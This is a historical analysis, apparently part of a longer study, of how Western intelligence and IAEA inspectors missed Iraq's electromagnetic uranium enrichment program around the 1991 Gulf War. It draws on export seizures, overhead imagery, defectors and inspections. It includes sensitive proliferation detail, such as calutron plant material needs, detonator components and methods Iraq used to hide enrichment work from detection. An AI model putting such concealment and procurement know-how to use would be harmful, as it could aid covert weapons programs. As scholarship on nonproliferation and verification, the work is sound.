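In September 1988 CSI Technologies, a company in the San Diego area, told the US Customs Service that Iraqi buyers wanted high-speed capacitors, which store electric charge and release it quickly. Customs agents spent the next 18 months on a sting operation (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Euromac, a British import company, paid $10,000 for 100 capacitors. Its customer in Iraq was Al Qa Qaa, the explosives works that was helping with the bomb. In March 1990 CSI shipped 40 of the capacitors as "electrical components for air conditioning equipment", according to the indictment quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1990). On 28 March, British police and customs officers seized the shipment at Heathrow as workers loaded it onto a plane for Baghdad, and arrested several people.

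The case made headlines around the world, but early accounts disagreed about what the officers had seized. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heathrow Seizure Sheds Light on Iraqi Nuclear Capacity* refers to krytrons, the very fast switches that release a capacitor's charge into a nuclear bomb's detonators. The only American manufacturer had given Customs 40 dummy krytrons, but according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the Iraqis had only expressed an interest in krytrons and the agents never got to use the dummies. A month later a British minister told Parliament that the goods were capacitors and that he knew of no Iraqi attempt to get krytrons in the United States (Hansard, 1990). The Los Angeles Times account suggests there had at least been talk of one.

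The capacitors show how a specification can make an ordinary product revealing. Time's *The Big Sting* notes that capacitors go into photocopiers and air conditioners, but that a very small one able to store 5,000 volts can set off a nuclear explosion when connected to a krytron. Even so, these capacitors might not have been meant for a bomb, because Al Qa Qaa also worked on missiles. According to The Independent, lawyers for two Euromac executives later argued on appeal that UN inspections had shown the devices had no part in the nuclear program. British customs had already taken the capacitors, so the inspectors could hardly have found them in Iraq, but they might have expected to find a design that used them. On the other hand, the weaponization group was having trouble making its own capacitors, so it had a reason to order some.

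German customs intercepted centrifuge parts at Frankfurt airport. Iraq had ordered 15 computer-controlled machine tools from a European manufacturer and supplied it with maraging steel for samples to prove that the machines could make centrifuge end caps and baffles. The IAEA reports that the authorities stopped the finished samples on their way to Iraq, and that the manufacturer never delivered five of the machines. In 1990, possibly in the same operation, German customs also confiscated forgings for centrifuge parts that an Iraqi front company had bought.

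These cases gave investigators names, drawings and a clear purpose, but not the location of the work. German officials and journalists questioned Stemmler in 1990 about the laboratory he had visited. He placed it in southeastern Baghdad, but it was at Rashdiya, to the north. His hosts had driven him there by a roundabout route.

The seizures were also a biased sample of what Iraq was buying. Customs officers can usually stop only goods that the law restricts, and the law restricted centrifuge equipment but not magnet iron. The seizures would therefore have suggested a centrifuge program whatever else Iraq was building. The IAEA later recalled that when its first team went in, in May 1991, one of the main objectives was still to find a suspected centrifuge program.

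### Should the volume have given EMIS away?

Davis and Kay left open whether the quantity of ordinary goods should have made intelligence services suspicious. Weak clues can add up, but only if one analyst sees them all and no innocent project explains several at once. Under those conditions, ten purchases that are each twice as likely in a country with an EMIS program as in one without would multiply the odds of such a program by about 1,000. But a new power station or steelworks would account for iron, copper, transformers and high-voltage equipment.

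An analyst would first have needed the sales records. Because the goods required no export license, governments had little reason to keep files on them. The named suppliers alone were in at least 12 countries, and the largest magnet order in the IAEA's example looked like a sale from one European company to another until the magnets reached the port.

The analyst would then have had to connect the Iraqi buyers. In *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons*, Hamza told ISIS that the head of the atomic energy commission divided shopping lists among several ministries "so that it wouldn't be traceable directly back to Atomic Energy". The commission's head also avoided ordering two or three related items from the same company.

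Even a complete list of Iraq's purchases might not have looked strange. The 5,600 tonnes of imported iron would have filled about 220 large trucks over several years, in a country that was importing entire factories. The total looks suspicious only next to what a calutron plant needs, such as 10,000 tonnes of soft iron, 600 tonnes of hollow copper and 1,500 very steady power supplies. *Indicators of Clandestine Production of Highly Enriched Uranium Using Gas Centrifuges*, which ISIS published after the war, lists purchases that point to a hidden centrifuge plant. Analysts could have compiled a similar list for calutron plants from the published American reports, but they did not expect anyone to build calutrons.

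The volume alone would therefore probably not have exposed EMIS. The copper was a better clue, because Iraq bought hundreds of tonnes of specialized hollow conductor from one company. Large generators and induction furnaces also use hollow conductors, so Iraq could have given an innocent explanation. But a visit to the generator or furnace would have tested that explanation, and the Iraqis thought these orders were risky. The power supplies could also have raised suspicion if anyone had asked why radio-frequency heating needed such a steady voltage.

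Both clues would have meant much more to someone already thinking of calutrons. The IAEA traced the iron to the European foundry within about six months of its first inspection, but by then the inspectors had seen the finished magnets and knew what to ask for.

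## Overhead images and the air war

Much of the iron and copper that Iraq bought abroad ended up at Tarmiya, in a hall bigger than a soccer field. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a U.S. Air Force study, led by the scholar Eliot Cohen, of the bombing campaign, American targeting files listed Tarmiya and its copy at Ash Sharqat before the war. Analysts did not realize that the two sites, Iraq's largest enrichment plants, had anything to do with uranium.

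### What images can establish

Satellites and reconnaissance aircraft photograph the outside of a site. Analysts can measure its buildings, trace its roads, fences and power lines, and find the guns and missiles that protect it. They can also follow construction and vehicle traffic by comparing images from different days. To work out what a site is for, they look for a signature, a set of visible features they associate with one kind of activity. At Iraqi airfields, for example, they treated S-shaped bunkers as a signature of chemical weapons.

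A roof hides what happens inside, even when analysts know what the building is. The manager of the Nasiriyah power station disconnected it from the national grid and shut it down on 19 January 1991, although bomb damage had not stopped it from generating power. The U.S. Air Force survey notes that analysts had trouble detecting this kind of shutdown, particularly from images.

Signatures can also mislead. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that UN inspectors visited most of the sites that American authorities had suspected of nuclear, biological or chemical work. The inspectors found evidence that chemical or biological weapons had been present during the war at only three sites in Iraq. American planners had not listed Khamisiyah, one of the three, as a nuclear, biological or chemical target. Iraq may have emptied some of the other sites before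 the bombing.

The search for Iraq's mobile missile launchers went even worse. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, although intelligence agencies had estimated that Iraq had fewer than 40. The U.S. Air Force survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Many of the objects aircrews hit were decoys or vehicles such as tanker trucks, which they could not distinguish from launchers on infrared or radar sensors.

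Outsiders cannot check how often American satellites photographed Tarmiya or how sharp the images were. The U.S. Air Force left the survey's report on space operations out of the public edition because it contained so many classified details that it would have made no sense with them removed.

### Why Tarmiya looked ordinary

Davis and Kay write that during the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. These were natural guesses, since foreign governments knew Iraq was working on both, and nobody had much reason to compare Tarmiya with the World War II calutron plant at Oak Ridge.

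Governments usually protect their most valuable sites, so analysts treat antiaircraft guns, missile batteries and rings of fencing as signs that a site matters. Tarmiya looked no better guarded than a civilian factory. It had no visible air defenses. Davis and Kay say it lacked multiple outer fences, while the Federation of American Scientists says it had no security fence at all.

Iraq could do without these barriers because Tarmiya lay inside a large military exclusion zone that kept outsiders far from the plant. Inspectors recognized the zone only later. Such a zone is harder to see from above than a fence because its edge may lie well outside an image of the plant and consist of little more than checkpoints on ordinary roads. The zone could not protect Tarmiya from aircraft, so Iraq accepted a real military risk, whether or not it did so to avoid attention.

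The electricity supply should have been the most revealing feature. Tarmiya's substation could deliver 175 megawatts, more than the whole capacity of the Taji power station in Baghdad and over 3 percent of the highest demand that Iraq's grid was thought to have met before the war. A factory this size would normally get its power from an overhead high-voltage line. Analysts can follow the pylons to the site and roughly estimate how much power it could use. Tarmiya's power instead came through a 30-kilovolt underground line from a major substation several kilometers away.

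The Federation of American Scientists may go too far in concluding that the site had "no visible electrical capacity". Davis and Kay place the 175-megawatt substation on the site, where analysts could probably have seen it if it stood in the open. But they would not have seen the pylons that usually draw attention to a site that uses a lot of electricity.

The underground supply suited a plant that was still mostly empty. In a standard three-phase system, the current is

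I = P / (√3 × V)

where P is the power and V the voltage. Delivering 175 megawatts at 30 kilovolts takes almost 3,400 amperes, several times what one underground cable usually carries, so the full plant would have needed a whole group of cables. The eight separators running in January 1991 had a share of the transformers worth about 15 megawatts. That takes only about 290 amperes, which a single cable could have handled.

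Tarmiya would probably have become easier to notice as Iraq installed more separators. Nearly all the electricity used by a calutron plant turns into heat, which the plant has to release into the air or a river. At full load, Tarmiya could have given off two and a half times as much heat as the Osirak reactor, which was designed for 70 megawatts. Infrared sensors might have detected that, but Tarmiya's eight separators were usually out of action and gave off little heat.

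Iraq may have chosen some of these features to protect against bombing rather than to fool photo analysts, though the effect on analysts was the same either way. An underground cable is harder to bomb as well as harder to see, and according to the U.S. Air Force survey, Iraq reorganized its program after the Osirak raid to make it less vulnerable to accurate bombing.

### The accidental strike

Early in the war, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets into the largest building at Tarmiya. Davis and Kay, who report this, do not give the date or explain why the pilot chose that building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment from it. Few factories would risk that many people to save machines from a building that could be bombed again at any moment, so Iraq evidently valued the equipment very highly.

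The images still could not show what the equipment was for, and the managers of an important missile factory might have reacted the same way. Air planners added Tarmiya to their list as a "suspected" nuclear facility, and large raids followed. Iraqi staff later told inspectors that B-52 bombers had taken part.

Ash Sharqat was a copy of Tarmiya with identical buildings, so anyone who recognized one plant could recognize the other. Davis and Kay write that American aircraft destroyed both sites after the response at Tarmiya had confirmed that site's importance.

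The U.S. Air Force survey gives a different account of Ash Sharqat. F-111 and F-117 aircraft bombed it as a suspected ballistic missile plant, and its part in uranium enrichment became fully clear only very late in the war or even afterwards. The two accounts could both be true if analysts had recognized that the buildings at Ash Sharqat and Tarmiya matched but had not settled what either plant made. But planners listed Tarmiya with the nuclear sites and Ash Sharqat with the missile sites, and they would presumably have listed the two together if everyone had accepted the match. The match therefore probably came late or had little influence on the target lists. By 2 March, two days after the fighting stopped, planners had Ash Sharqat on a list of nuclear targets to bomb if the war resumed.

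### Two targets and 21 facilities

A planning group in Riyadh, known as the Black Hole, chose the targets for the air campaign. On 16 January 1991, just before the bombing began, its list contained two nuclear targets, Tuwaitha and the uranium mine at Al Qaim. The JAEIC chairman later named the same two places to Congress. The table, which uses the U.S. Air Force survey's figures, shows how the count changed.

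| Date | Nuclear sites | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 1991 | 2 | Nuclear targets on the Black Hole's list |
| End of February 1991 | 8 | Nuclear targets identified by the end of the war |
| End of October 1991 | 21 | Facilities that UN inspectors had found to be involved in the program |

Inspectors described 16 of the facilities they found as "main facilities". If Tuwaitha and Al Qaim were both among them, the planners had one in eight of these on their target list when the war began.

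The comparison is a reasonable measure of what planners could deliberately attack as part of the nuclear program, but a less reliable measure of what analysts had seen. Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were missing from the nuclear list although both already had entries in the targeting files. The images had captured both sites, but analysts had misinterpreted them. Counting sites also gives a small workshop the same weight as a complex like Tuwaitha.

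Al Atheer, where Iraq planned to design and assemble a nuclear bomb, was added to the target list only in the final days of the war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Osirak and Beyond* (2002), the last bomb an F-117 dropped in the war was aimed at this site and caused only light damage.

American aircraft never attacked Al Furat, the planned centrifuge factory south of Baghdad. In October 1991, Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams said the military had taken it for "a general industrial facility" (Los Angeles Times, *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says*). The same article cites a New York Times report that Al Furat was producing centrifuges. But a later CIA study, *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination During the Persian Gulf War*, describes it as an empty shell at the time of the war, which fits the Iraqi schedule much better.

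The analysts' mistake is easy to understand, because an empty factory looks like any other empty factory. Western governments had evidence that Iraq was buying centrifuge parts, and they could see a new industrial building, but apparently had nothing to connect the two. Bombing Al Furat would have deprived Iraq of a building it needed for mass production, but would not have stopped any centrifuges already in use.

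Senior Pentagon officials blamed bad weather as well as faulty intelligence for the failure to destroy Al Furat and Al Atheer, according to the Los Angeles Times article. The weather might help explain why Al Atheer survived with little damage, but it cannot explain why nobody tried to bomb Al Furat.

The U.S. Air Force survey also criticizes the planning. It accepts that intelligence agencies could hardly have produced as complete a picture as inspectors later pieced together over months on the ground, but says that planners do not appear to have asked how far Iraq could use concealment and deception to protect its programs from bombing. This criticism seems justified. Planners could not have known where every hidden site was, but Iraq had an obvious reason to hide its nuclear work after losing Osirak, so they could have treated a list of two sites as probably incomplete.

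### Claims of damage

At the end of the war, the official damage reports looked good. The Defense Intelligence Agency counted five of the eight known nuclear targets as destroyed, two as damaged and only one as still operational. GAO reports that 16 of 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites were assessed during the war as successfully destroyed. Those 21 sites are not the same set as the 21 nuclear facilities that inspectors found.

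Both assessments measured success against the sites analysts knew about. Even if all seven destroyed or damaged nuclear targets were among the inspectors' 21 facilities, they were only a third of the total. GAO also points out that agencies classified sites inconsistently and usually by their main activity, so a conventional weapons depot with one chemical bunker might not count as a chemical site.

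The second difficulty was that an image of a destroyed building could not show whether anything important was still inside. The bombing of Tuwaitha was extremely accurate. The IAEA reports that it hit every important building in the center and put each one out of action immediately. But once the war began, Iraq moved nuclear fuel and critical machinery out of such sites into nearby fields and other places where bombers were unlikely to look.

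The destruction also made the inspectors' work harder. They arrived at Tuwaitha in May to look for a secret program and found no buildings or equipment from which they could work out what it had involved. Iraq had added to the damage by demolishing some buildings and bulldozing rubble into others from neighboring buildings.

Official descriptions still differed after the war. The Defense Department's *Final Report Overview*, part of its official account of the war, says Iraq's nuclear, chemical, biological and missile facilities had been "underestimated before the war" but "significantly damaged". Williams said Al Atheer had been "neutralized" and argued that research there could not have helped Iraq fight the war. That may be true, but it was a weak standard for a campaign meant to stop Iraq from making nuclear weapons. Enough of Al Atheer was left standing that inspectors had its production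 buildings blown up in 1992.

The U.S. Air Force survey is much harsher, concluding that the air campaign no more than "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for nuclear weapons. That is fair for the long-term program, since Iraq kept its scientists, many of its machines and several undamaged sites. But it understates the effect on the crash program, which depended on a laboratory at Tuwaitha. The planners did know about Tuwaitha, and bombing it interrupted Iraq's quickest route to a bomb, even though the reactor fuel survived.

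### Following the magnets

Images became much more useful after the war, when Iraq had to hide its equipment from inspectors. In May and early June 1991, observers repeatedly saw Iraqis bury large circular objects near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, dig them up and move them. They counted more than 20 of these objects on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxes under tarpaulins. Davis and Kay do not name the source of these observations, but the inspectors were receiving overhead images from UN member states.

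Observers could now see the separators' magnet poles, which were large and unusually shaped and had previously been under a roof. The way the Iraqis handled the poles was just as informative, because they kept burying them and digging them up. Iraq told the first inspection team that Tarmiya was a factory for electrical transformers, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but such a factory would have had no need to do that.

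The Federation of American Scientists says the movement of these objects led to the positive identification of the calutron program. That gives the images slightly too much credit, because an Iraqi defector had described a huge EMIS project during the first inspection. Davis and Kay say his testimony made it much easier to work out what Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were for. The images showed where the equipment was from week to week, which he could not provide.

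Even then, the information soon went out of date. On 23 June inspectors went to a military site at Abu Ghraib to find the equipment. They photographed boxes through the fence, but Iraqi officials refused to let them in. When they entered three days later, the site was empty. On 28 June they arrived without warning at another site, near Fallujah, and photographed trucks driving away with the magnet parts.

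## Human sources, scientific contacts and physical samples

According to American officials, the defector who described Iraq's electromagnetic project in May 1991 was the first person to tell them about it. By then the project was about nine years old, and thousands of people worked in the nuclear program.

### Sources inside Iraq before the war

Governments rarely publish what their agents tell them, so the best evidence of how little they knew is their estimates. In late 1990 American analysts still saw no coordinated weapons program, and Britain's JIC thought Iraq was using only centrifuges. An informant in PC-3's offices could have corrected the Americans, and one in the main hall at Tarmiya could have corrected the JIC. The British had some indications, possibly from a person or an intercepted message, that Saddam had authorized a project to use the reactor fuel. If either government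 had an informant inside the electromagnetic program, it seems that the informant's reports did not reach its analysts or that the analysts did not believe them.

The regime made it dangerous to talk. It had jailed Jafar before putting him in charge of enrichment, and Iraqis abroad had to worry about relatives at home. The engineer who defected in 1991 had trained abroad and went back in May 1990 to get his family out, but the government put him to work in the nuclear program.

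Secrecy within the program also limited what most employees could have revealed, because even factory managers and planners apparently knew only their own part of it. A machinist could have described enormous iron discs to a foreign agent, but the agent would still have needed someone who could recognize what they were for.

Western governments may also have had less interest in looking for nuclear work. Davis and Kay raise the possibility that the American tilt toward Iraq during its war with Iran helped the program. But friendlier relations could also have given American officials more chances to meet Iraqis who knew about it.

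The United States turned down at least one chance to gain a scientific contact in Iraq. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, visited in 1982 and concluded that Iraq's publicly known facilities were not making bombs. Jafar wanted to borrow separated isotopes from Oak Ridge to study how neutrons scatter from the nuclei of rare-earth elements, and Wilson took the request to the US Department of Energy. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) quotes Wilson's later account that the loan could have come with a scientific collaborator "reporting to any intelligence agency he wished", but that no American official wanted to appear to help Iraq.

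André Gsponer, one of the report's contributors, suspects that Jafar really wanted a link with Oak Ridge, where a few wartime calutrons were still running. That is possible, but those calutrons were making isotopes for research, so the request also made sense as ordinary physics. Either way, the collaborator would have been working with the head of Iraq's secret enrichment research, though Jafar would presumably have kept him away from that work.

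Iraq made better use of such contacts. According to ISIS's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, Iraqi intelligence ran student networks in the United States that gave the program access to university and laboratory libraries. ISIS also reports, largely from Khidhir Hamza's own account, that his visit to an American national laboratory helped Iraq invent a cover story for buying an accelerator for the EMIS program.

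### The engineer who fled in May 1991

The defector reportedly drove up to an American military checkpoint in northern Iraq and asked for asylum, which no Iraqi scientist could have done before the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* (1991) called him a senior nuclear scientist. Officials familiar with his testimony later described him as a young electrical engineer with no specific training in calutrons, and Davis and Kay also call him an electrical engineer. The later description is more believable, and it affects how much weight his claims deserve, because an engineer could know what machines he had worked on without knowing how much uranium they had produced.

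He told the Americans that Iraq had put much of its nuclear effort into calutrons, with pilot work at Tuwaitha and a large production site at Tarmiya. He also said the project lacked depth in skilled staff. According to a radio report cited by the Los Angeles Times, he said that bombing had missed some nuclear facilities and failed to destroy others in deeply buried bunkers. He was right about the missed facilities, but the big plants inspectors later found were in ordinary above-ground buildings. Either he was wrong about the bunkers or the radio report misstated what he said.

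Inspectors could check his story quickly because they were already in Iraq. Their first team had visited Tarmiya in May and ruled out a centrifuge plant and a missile factory, but had not established what the site was for. Calutrons explained why two of its halls needed so much electricity and why the site had cranes, large cooling systems and chemical plants next door. They also explained the heavy round objects that Iraqis kept burying and moving. On 7 July, less than two months after he fled, Iraq admitted to having calutrons. A week later inspectors reached the matching plant at Ash Sharqat.

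Anyone who walked through Tarmiya could see nearly all of this evidence. The engineer mainly helped by getting people to compare it with a particular machine. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts had dismissed that machine as slow and inefficient.

The uranium figures attributed to him were much less reliable. In June 1991 press reports said he had told the Americans that Iraq had secretly made 40 kilograms of HEU. Officials who knew his testimony doubted this, and one compared him to a car worker who installs a single part and then says how fast the car can go. At weapons grade, 40 kilograms would contain about 37 kilograms of uranium-235. If Tarmiya's eight separators had worked exactly as designed from the day each one started, they would have collected less than one kilogram of uranium-235. The prototypes at Tuwaitha could not have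 made up the difference.

Some American officials were angry that the defection had become public. One told the Los Angeles Times that Saddam might now put his remaining nuclear scientists under close surveillance, making it harder for American intelligence to contact them. Defections continued after the leak, and by late September at least three Iraqis with detailed knowledge of the program had fled since the war, according to a senior Pentagon official. He said that a recent defector had identified the Baghdad building and room where inspectors found the program's documents that month.

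### A question about a magnet in 1979

Gsponer, who later analyzed Iraq's separators with Jean-Pierre Hurni, says he worked out twelve years before the inspections that Iraq was interested in calutrons. In 1979 he was working at CERN on NA10, an experiment that used a large magnet. That spring Klaus Freudenreich, the physicist in charge of the magnet, told him that an Iraqi engineer had come to ask how it was built. The engineer said Jafar had sent him. Jafar had worked with Freudenreich at CERN a few years earlier.

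The engineer said Iraq might use such a magnet to store energy. The two physicists found this odd, because storing energy would have required a superconducting magnet and NA10's was conventional. Gsponer looked for another explanation. The magnet was about four meters across, with six iron wedges arranged around its axis like every other segment of an orange. The gaps between the wedges could have held six calutron tanks, and the design saved iron, as the ovals at Oak Ridge had.

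Gsponer seems to have recorded this idea in 1980, when he drafted a paper on particle accelerators and nuclear weapons for a conference reviewing the NPT. The draft described EMIS as within reach of many countries and said that Iraq had "recently showed strong interest in the technology of large magnets". He cut the whole chapter before sending the paper to the delegations, both to shorten it and because he feared for his own safety and that of former colleagues. Attackers had been targeting Iraq's nuclear suppliers and staff in Europe. The sentence is known only because he and Hurni quoted it in 1995, but he had shown the draft to several scientists who may be able to confirm it.

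If the quotation is accurate, Gsponer had connected Iraq's interest in magnets with enrichment long before the Gulf War. But the draft did not say Iraq had chosen calutrons or was building any. He says he never named Iraq in his prewar publications, so his public warnings about the technology could not have alerted anyone to the visit. By 1990 he had begun to think he might have exaggerated its importance, and he did not believe Iraq could have made much progress toward a bomb. The news about the calutrons in July 1991 shocked him.

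Gsponer's later accounts are more confident and less consistent. The 1995 report describes one engineer, but in his 2001 retrospective Gsponer says that Iraqi engineers "repeatedly approached" Freudenreich, and that everything he himself had concluded since 1979 had been confirmed. The visit probably happened, because the physicist responsible for the magnet confirmed it to a Geneva newspaper in 1995. But he saw no particular significance in it and said the engineer had received only information available in the scientific literature.

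CERN's director-general objected that Iraq had ended up with a different magnet design. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, wrote that the NA10 design was "of no conceivable interest for calutrons". That is too strong, because physicists had long known that a magnetic field of this shape could separate isotopes, and a Russian separator used one. Iraq's eventual design was much simpler, though, and Gsponer and Hurni concede that the NA10 coils would have been very hard for Iraq to make.

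Jafar himself gives a later date for the choice of EMIS. In an unpublished English text quoted by Erkman and colleagues, he says that Iraq compared three enrichment methods in the second half of 1981 and chose EMIS before the end of the year. Hamza, however, told ISIS in 1999 that Iraq had collected magnet-design software for EMIS in the 1970s, and that Jafar had brought home CERN's entire library of programs. Hamza's story only weakly supports Gsponer's, because the software could have served many kinds of magnet and because Gsponer had sent his report to Albright, the head of ISIS, before ISIS interviewed Hamza. Even so, Iraq could have been exploring calutrons in 1979 and chosen them in 1981.

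A Western intelligence officer who heard about the visit would have had trouble distinguishing it from an ordinary scientific visit. CERN welcomed visitors from any country, and a former CERN researcher might well send an engineer to look at an unusual new magnet. The implausible explanation was the best reason for suspicion, but the engineer might simply have misunderstood energy storage. If a country studying calutrons was five times as likely to make such an inquiry as one that was not, the visit would have raised initial odds of 1 to 50 only to 1 to 10. That would have justified a few more questions, but not an estimate that Iraq was building an enrichment plant.

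The inquiry would have looked more suspicious alongside the search for magnet software, the request for Oak Ridge isotopes and the attempt to buy an accelerator. But these episodes involved different institutions, some of the evidence surfaced only years later, and few people were looking for calutrons. A 1982 report from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, did suggest that a country with plenty of money, electricity and labor might find calutrons attractive, but its list of 20 countries that had done calutron research did not include Iraq.

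Erkman and colleagues suggest that Western governments knew about Iraq's program and found it politically useful. Those governments did know that Iraq was interested in a bomb, but nothing in the declassified estimates indicates that they knew about the calutrons. Gsponer's evidence does not show that they did, because he had withheld the most relevant part of it from publication.

### Particles from former hostages

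After invading Kuwait, Iraq held Western civilians at strategic sites to deter attacks, and released them in December 1990. In the summer of 1991, an unnamed American official claimed that particles removed from hostages held near nuclear sites had shown evidence of calutron activity. The evidence had not been considered conclusive, and officials would not say what the particles contained.

Such particles could in principle have exposed the program. Very little uranium-235 reaches a calutron's uranium-238 pocket, so the uranium collected there can be far more depleted than the waste from other enrichment plants, which usually still contains a few tenths of a percent uranium-235. A speck of this uranium on someone's clothes would have been hard to explain without calutrons. Highly enriched particles from Tuwaitha would have been more ambiguous, because Iraq had declared the HEU reactor fuel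 it kept there.

One anonymous remark, made after the calutrons had become public, is not enough to establish that a laboratory found this. If it did, the finding had not changed the official assessment by April 1991, when the JAEIC chairman's briefing notes still listed no enrichment work at Tuwaitha.

### Khidhir Hamza

Khidir Hamza's testimony became less reliable as he moved from what he had seen to what he wanted people to believe about Iraq. He was a physicist trained in the United States who joined Iraq's atomic energy commission in 1970 and left the country in 1994. He worked at the Institute for Science and International Security from 1997 to 1999, and in 2000 he published a memoir that presented him as Saddam's bomb maker.

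Hamza clearly knew a good deal about the early program, and ISIS drew on him for its account of how Iraq gathered information abroad, while warning that his experiences were not the "final word". But he also claimed to have led the weapons program, although Jafar had led it. Scott Ritter, a former UN inspector, said that Hamza's name did not appear in the personnel records inspectors had seized, and that he no longer worked for the program in 1990. Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a professional liar.

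Kamel had spent years hiding the program, and Ritter was arguing against a war that Hamza's testimony helped to justify. Albright's judgment is more credible because he had employed Hamza and had less reason to discredit him. Albright said Hamza had good information about the period before leaving Iraq but had later begun making irresponsible claims.

Hamza's account of the bomb shows how accurate details could make an exaggerated claim sound convincing. He said that during the Gulf War he had completed a device about four feet across that lacked only its nuclear core. The size matches the design Iraq was closest to finishing, but the lenses and initiator were also incomplete.

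In 2002 Hamza, who had been out of Iraq for eight years, told the US Senate that the country had more than ten tons of uranium and one ton of slightly enriched uranium, enough for three weapons by 2005. The enriched uranium was presumably part of the Italian stock, which inspectors had known about for years. If it was enriched to 2.6 percent, the two quantities together would have contained almost 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and three implosion weapons need about 56. But Iraq would have needed a working enrichment plant to make the weapons material, and it did not have one.

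## On-site inspection and documents, before and after the war

Foreign governments seem to have had no informant inside Iraq's enrichment program before the war, but IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, where the program began, twice a year. Iraqi engineers built and tested several generations of separators there during this period. In May 1991 inspectors returned with the much wider rights that Resolution 687 gave them. By October they had found most of the main sites and proved that Iraq had been designing a bomb. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them, so the better results came from their new rights and from the information that governments had begun to give them.

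### Twice a year at Tuwaitha

Prewar inspections covered two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), a former senior safeguards official who led one of the 1991 teams, says in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors on a routine visit had no right to search the rest.

According to Khidhir Hamza, whose account the Middle East Policy Council reports, Iraqi escorts also led the inspectors along fixed paths that avoided the buildings with secret research, and staff spent days rehearsing answers to likely questions. Hamza is not always reliable, but his account fits Thorne's description of how little of the site the inspectors covered. The IAEA reportedly learned how many buildings its staff had never entered only after the war, from aerial photographs. Iraq also knew the agency's procedures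 well, because an Iraqi physicist, Abdul-Wahid Al-Saji, had worked as an IAEA inspector.

Iraq even cheated in the part of Tuwaitha that inspectors did visit. The Soviet-built reactor came with a model fuel bundle for display. Davis and Kay report that Iraqi staff filled the model with uranium and used it to produce about 3 grams of plutonium, which they separated in secret. They obtained another 3 grams from fuel elements that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Six grams is about a thousandth of what a bomb needs, but the work gave Iraqi chemists practice in reprocessing, and the inspectors did not notice it.

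The IAEA had never used its right to special inspections, which go beyond the places and dates of routine visits. It would have needed a reason to request one and a specific site to inspect, and checks of declared material were unlikely to provide either. Governments might have provided both, but the agency's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

Dillon and Baute think that press reports from the late 1980s should have made people suspicious. Thorne says that the press had only speculated and that no hard information was available. The IAEA could hardly have learned from speculation which building to enter, but speculation could have justified asking Iraq what the other three quarters of Tuwaitha were for. Iraq could have refused to answer or to let inspectors in, but a refusal would at least have given other governments something to investigate.

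Davis and Kay call the undetected growth of electromagnetic separation to industrial scale "a serious failure of international safeguards". Dillon and Baute concede that this is essentially true but blame the system rather than its staff. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) adds that governments had thought the system adequate because they expected NPT members to keep their promises.

This defense is convincing for the separators, because even an inspector who followed the prewar rules perfectly would never have seen one. It is less convincing for the plutonium, since Iraq made it with a reactor that inspectors were visiting. The IAEA's directors had also chosen their own policy on intelligence. Thorne, Dillon and Baute all worked for the agency, so they had some interest in blaming the rules, but Davis and Kay make the same point about declared material in an otherwise critical article.

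### From the April declarations to the July admission

Iraq's two declarations of April 1991 left out its main enrichment and weapons sites, although Thorne says that in the second, on 27 April, Iraq admitted to some material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about. The declarations were still useful because they put Iraq on record. Leaving out an enrichment machine was a violation, even if Iraq said the machine was for peaceful research.

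The first team had 35 members and split into two groups at Tuwaitha. One group looked for the reactor fuel and quickly found most of it. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and they readily showed inspectors where it was. The other group tried to work out what Iraq had been doing at the rest of the site, but found stripped buildings and signs that somebody had burned records. This was suspicious because Iraq had helped with material it had already declared but destroyed evidence of its other work.

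At Tarmiya, the team ruled out a centrifuge plant and a missile factory. Iraq said the site made transformers, but that did not fit the large number of identical electrical distribution cabinets. Four of the five main buildings had clearly never held process equipment. The inspectors could not tell what the fifth was for. They took photographs, which veterans of the American calutron program of World War II studied after the team had left.

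The veterans examined the photographs around the time a defector described the electromagnetic project and overhead images showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs. It is hard to say which of the three mattered most, but the photographs were taken inside a plant that analysts had previously seen only from above, and they reached some of the few people who knew what a calutron plant looked like.

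The inspectors had few resources of their own. Gallucci (1998), an American diplomat who was UNSCOM's first deputy head, recalled in an oral history that the early missions had to travel in Iraqi buses and sent coded messages using two copies of the same cheap novel. He said American intelligence agencies would question inspectors who came back from Iraq, but the idea that they would share anything sensitive in return "was hilarious". He thought the agencies took two or three months to change their minds.

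By late June the inspectors had good information about where the buried equipment had gone, but Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every inspection so far. When Iraqi officials kept the second team out of the military site at Abu Ghraib, the inspectors heard heavy machinery starting up inside, and the equipment was gone before they got in. Gallucci left Iraq to argue that the government was obstructing the inspections.

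On 28 June the team arrived without warning at a military transport compound near Fallujah. Davis and Kay, who were both there, believe it was the first no-notice inspection ever. Guards again refused to open the gate but let some inspectors climb a water tower inside the fence. From the top, the inspectors saw about 100 trucks driving out of the back of the compound into the desert.

Other members of the team made a 30-kilometer detour around the site and caught up with the convoy. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that much of the equipment was uncovered and several trucks had stalled. Iraqi security men fired at the inspectors, according to Davis and Kay, or into the air, according to Gallucci. They stopped and searched the photographers but did not get the film. When the UN demanded to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one at Fallujah, and the team spent two days confirming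 that it was not carrying the equipment in the photographs.

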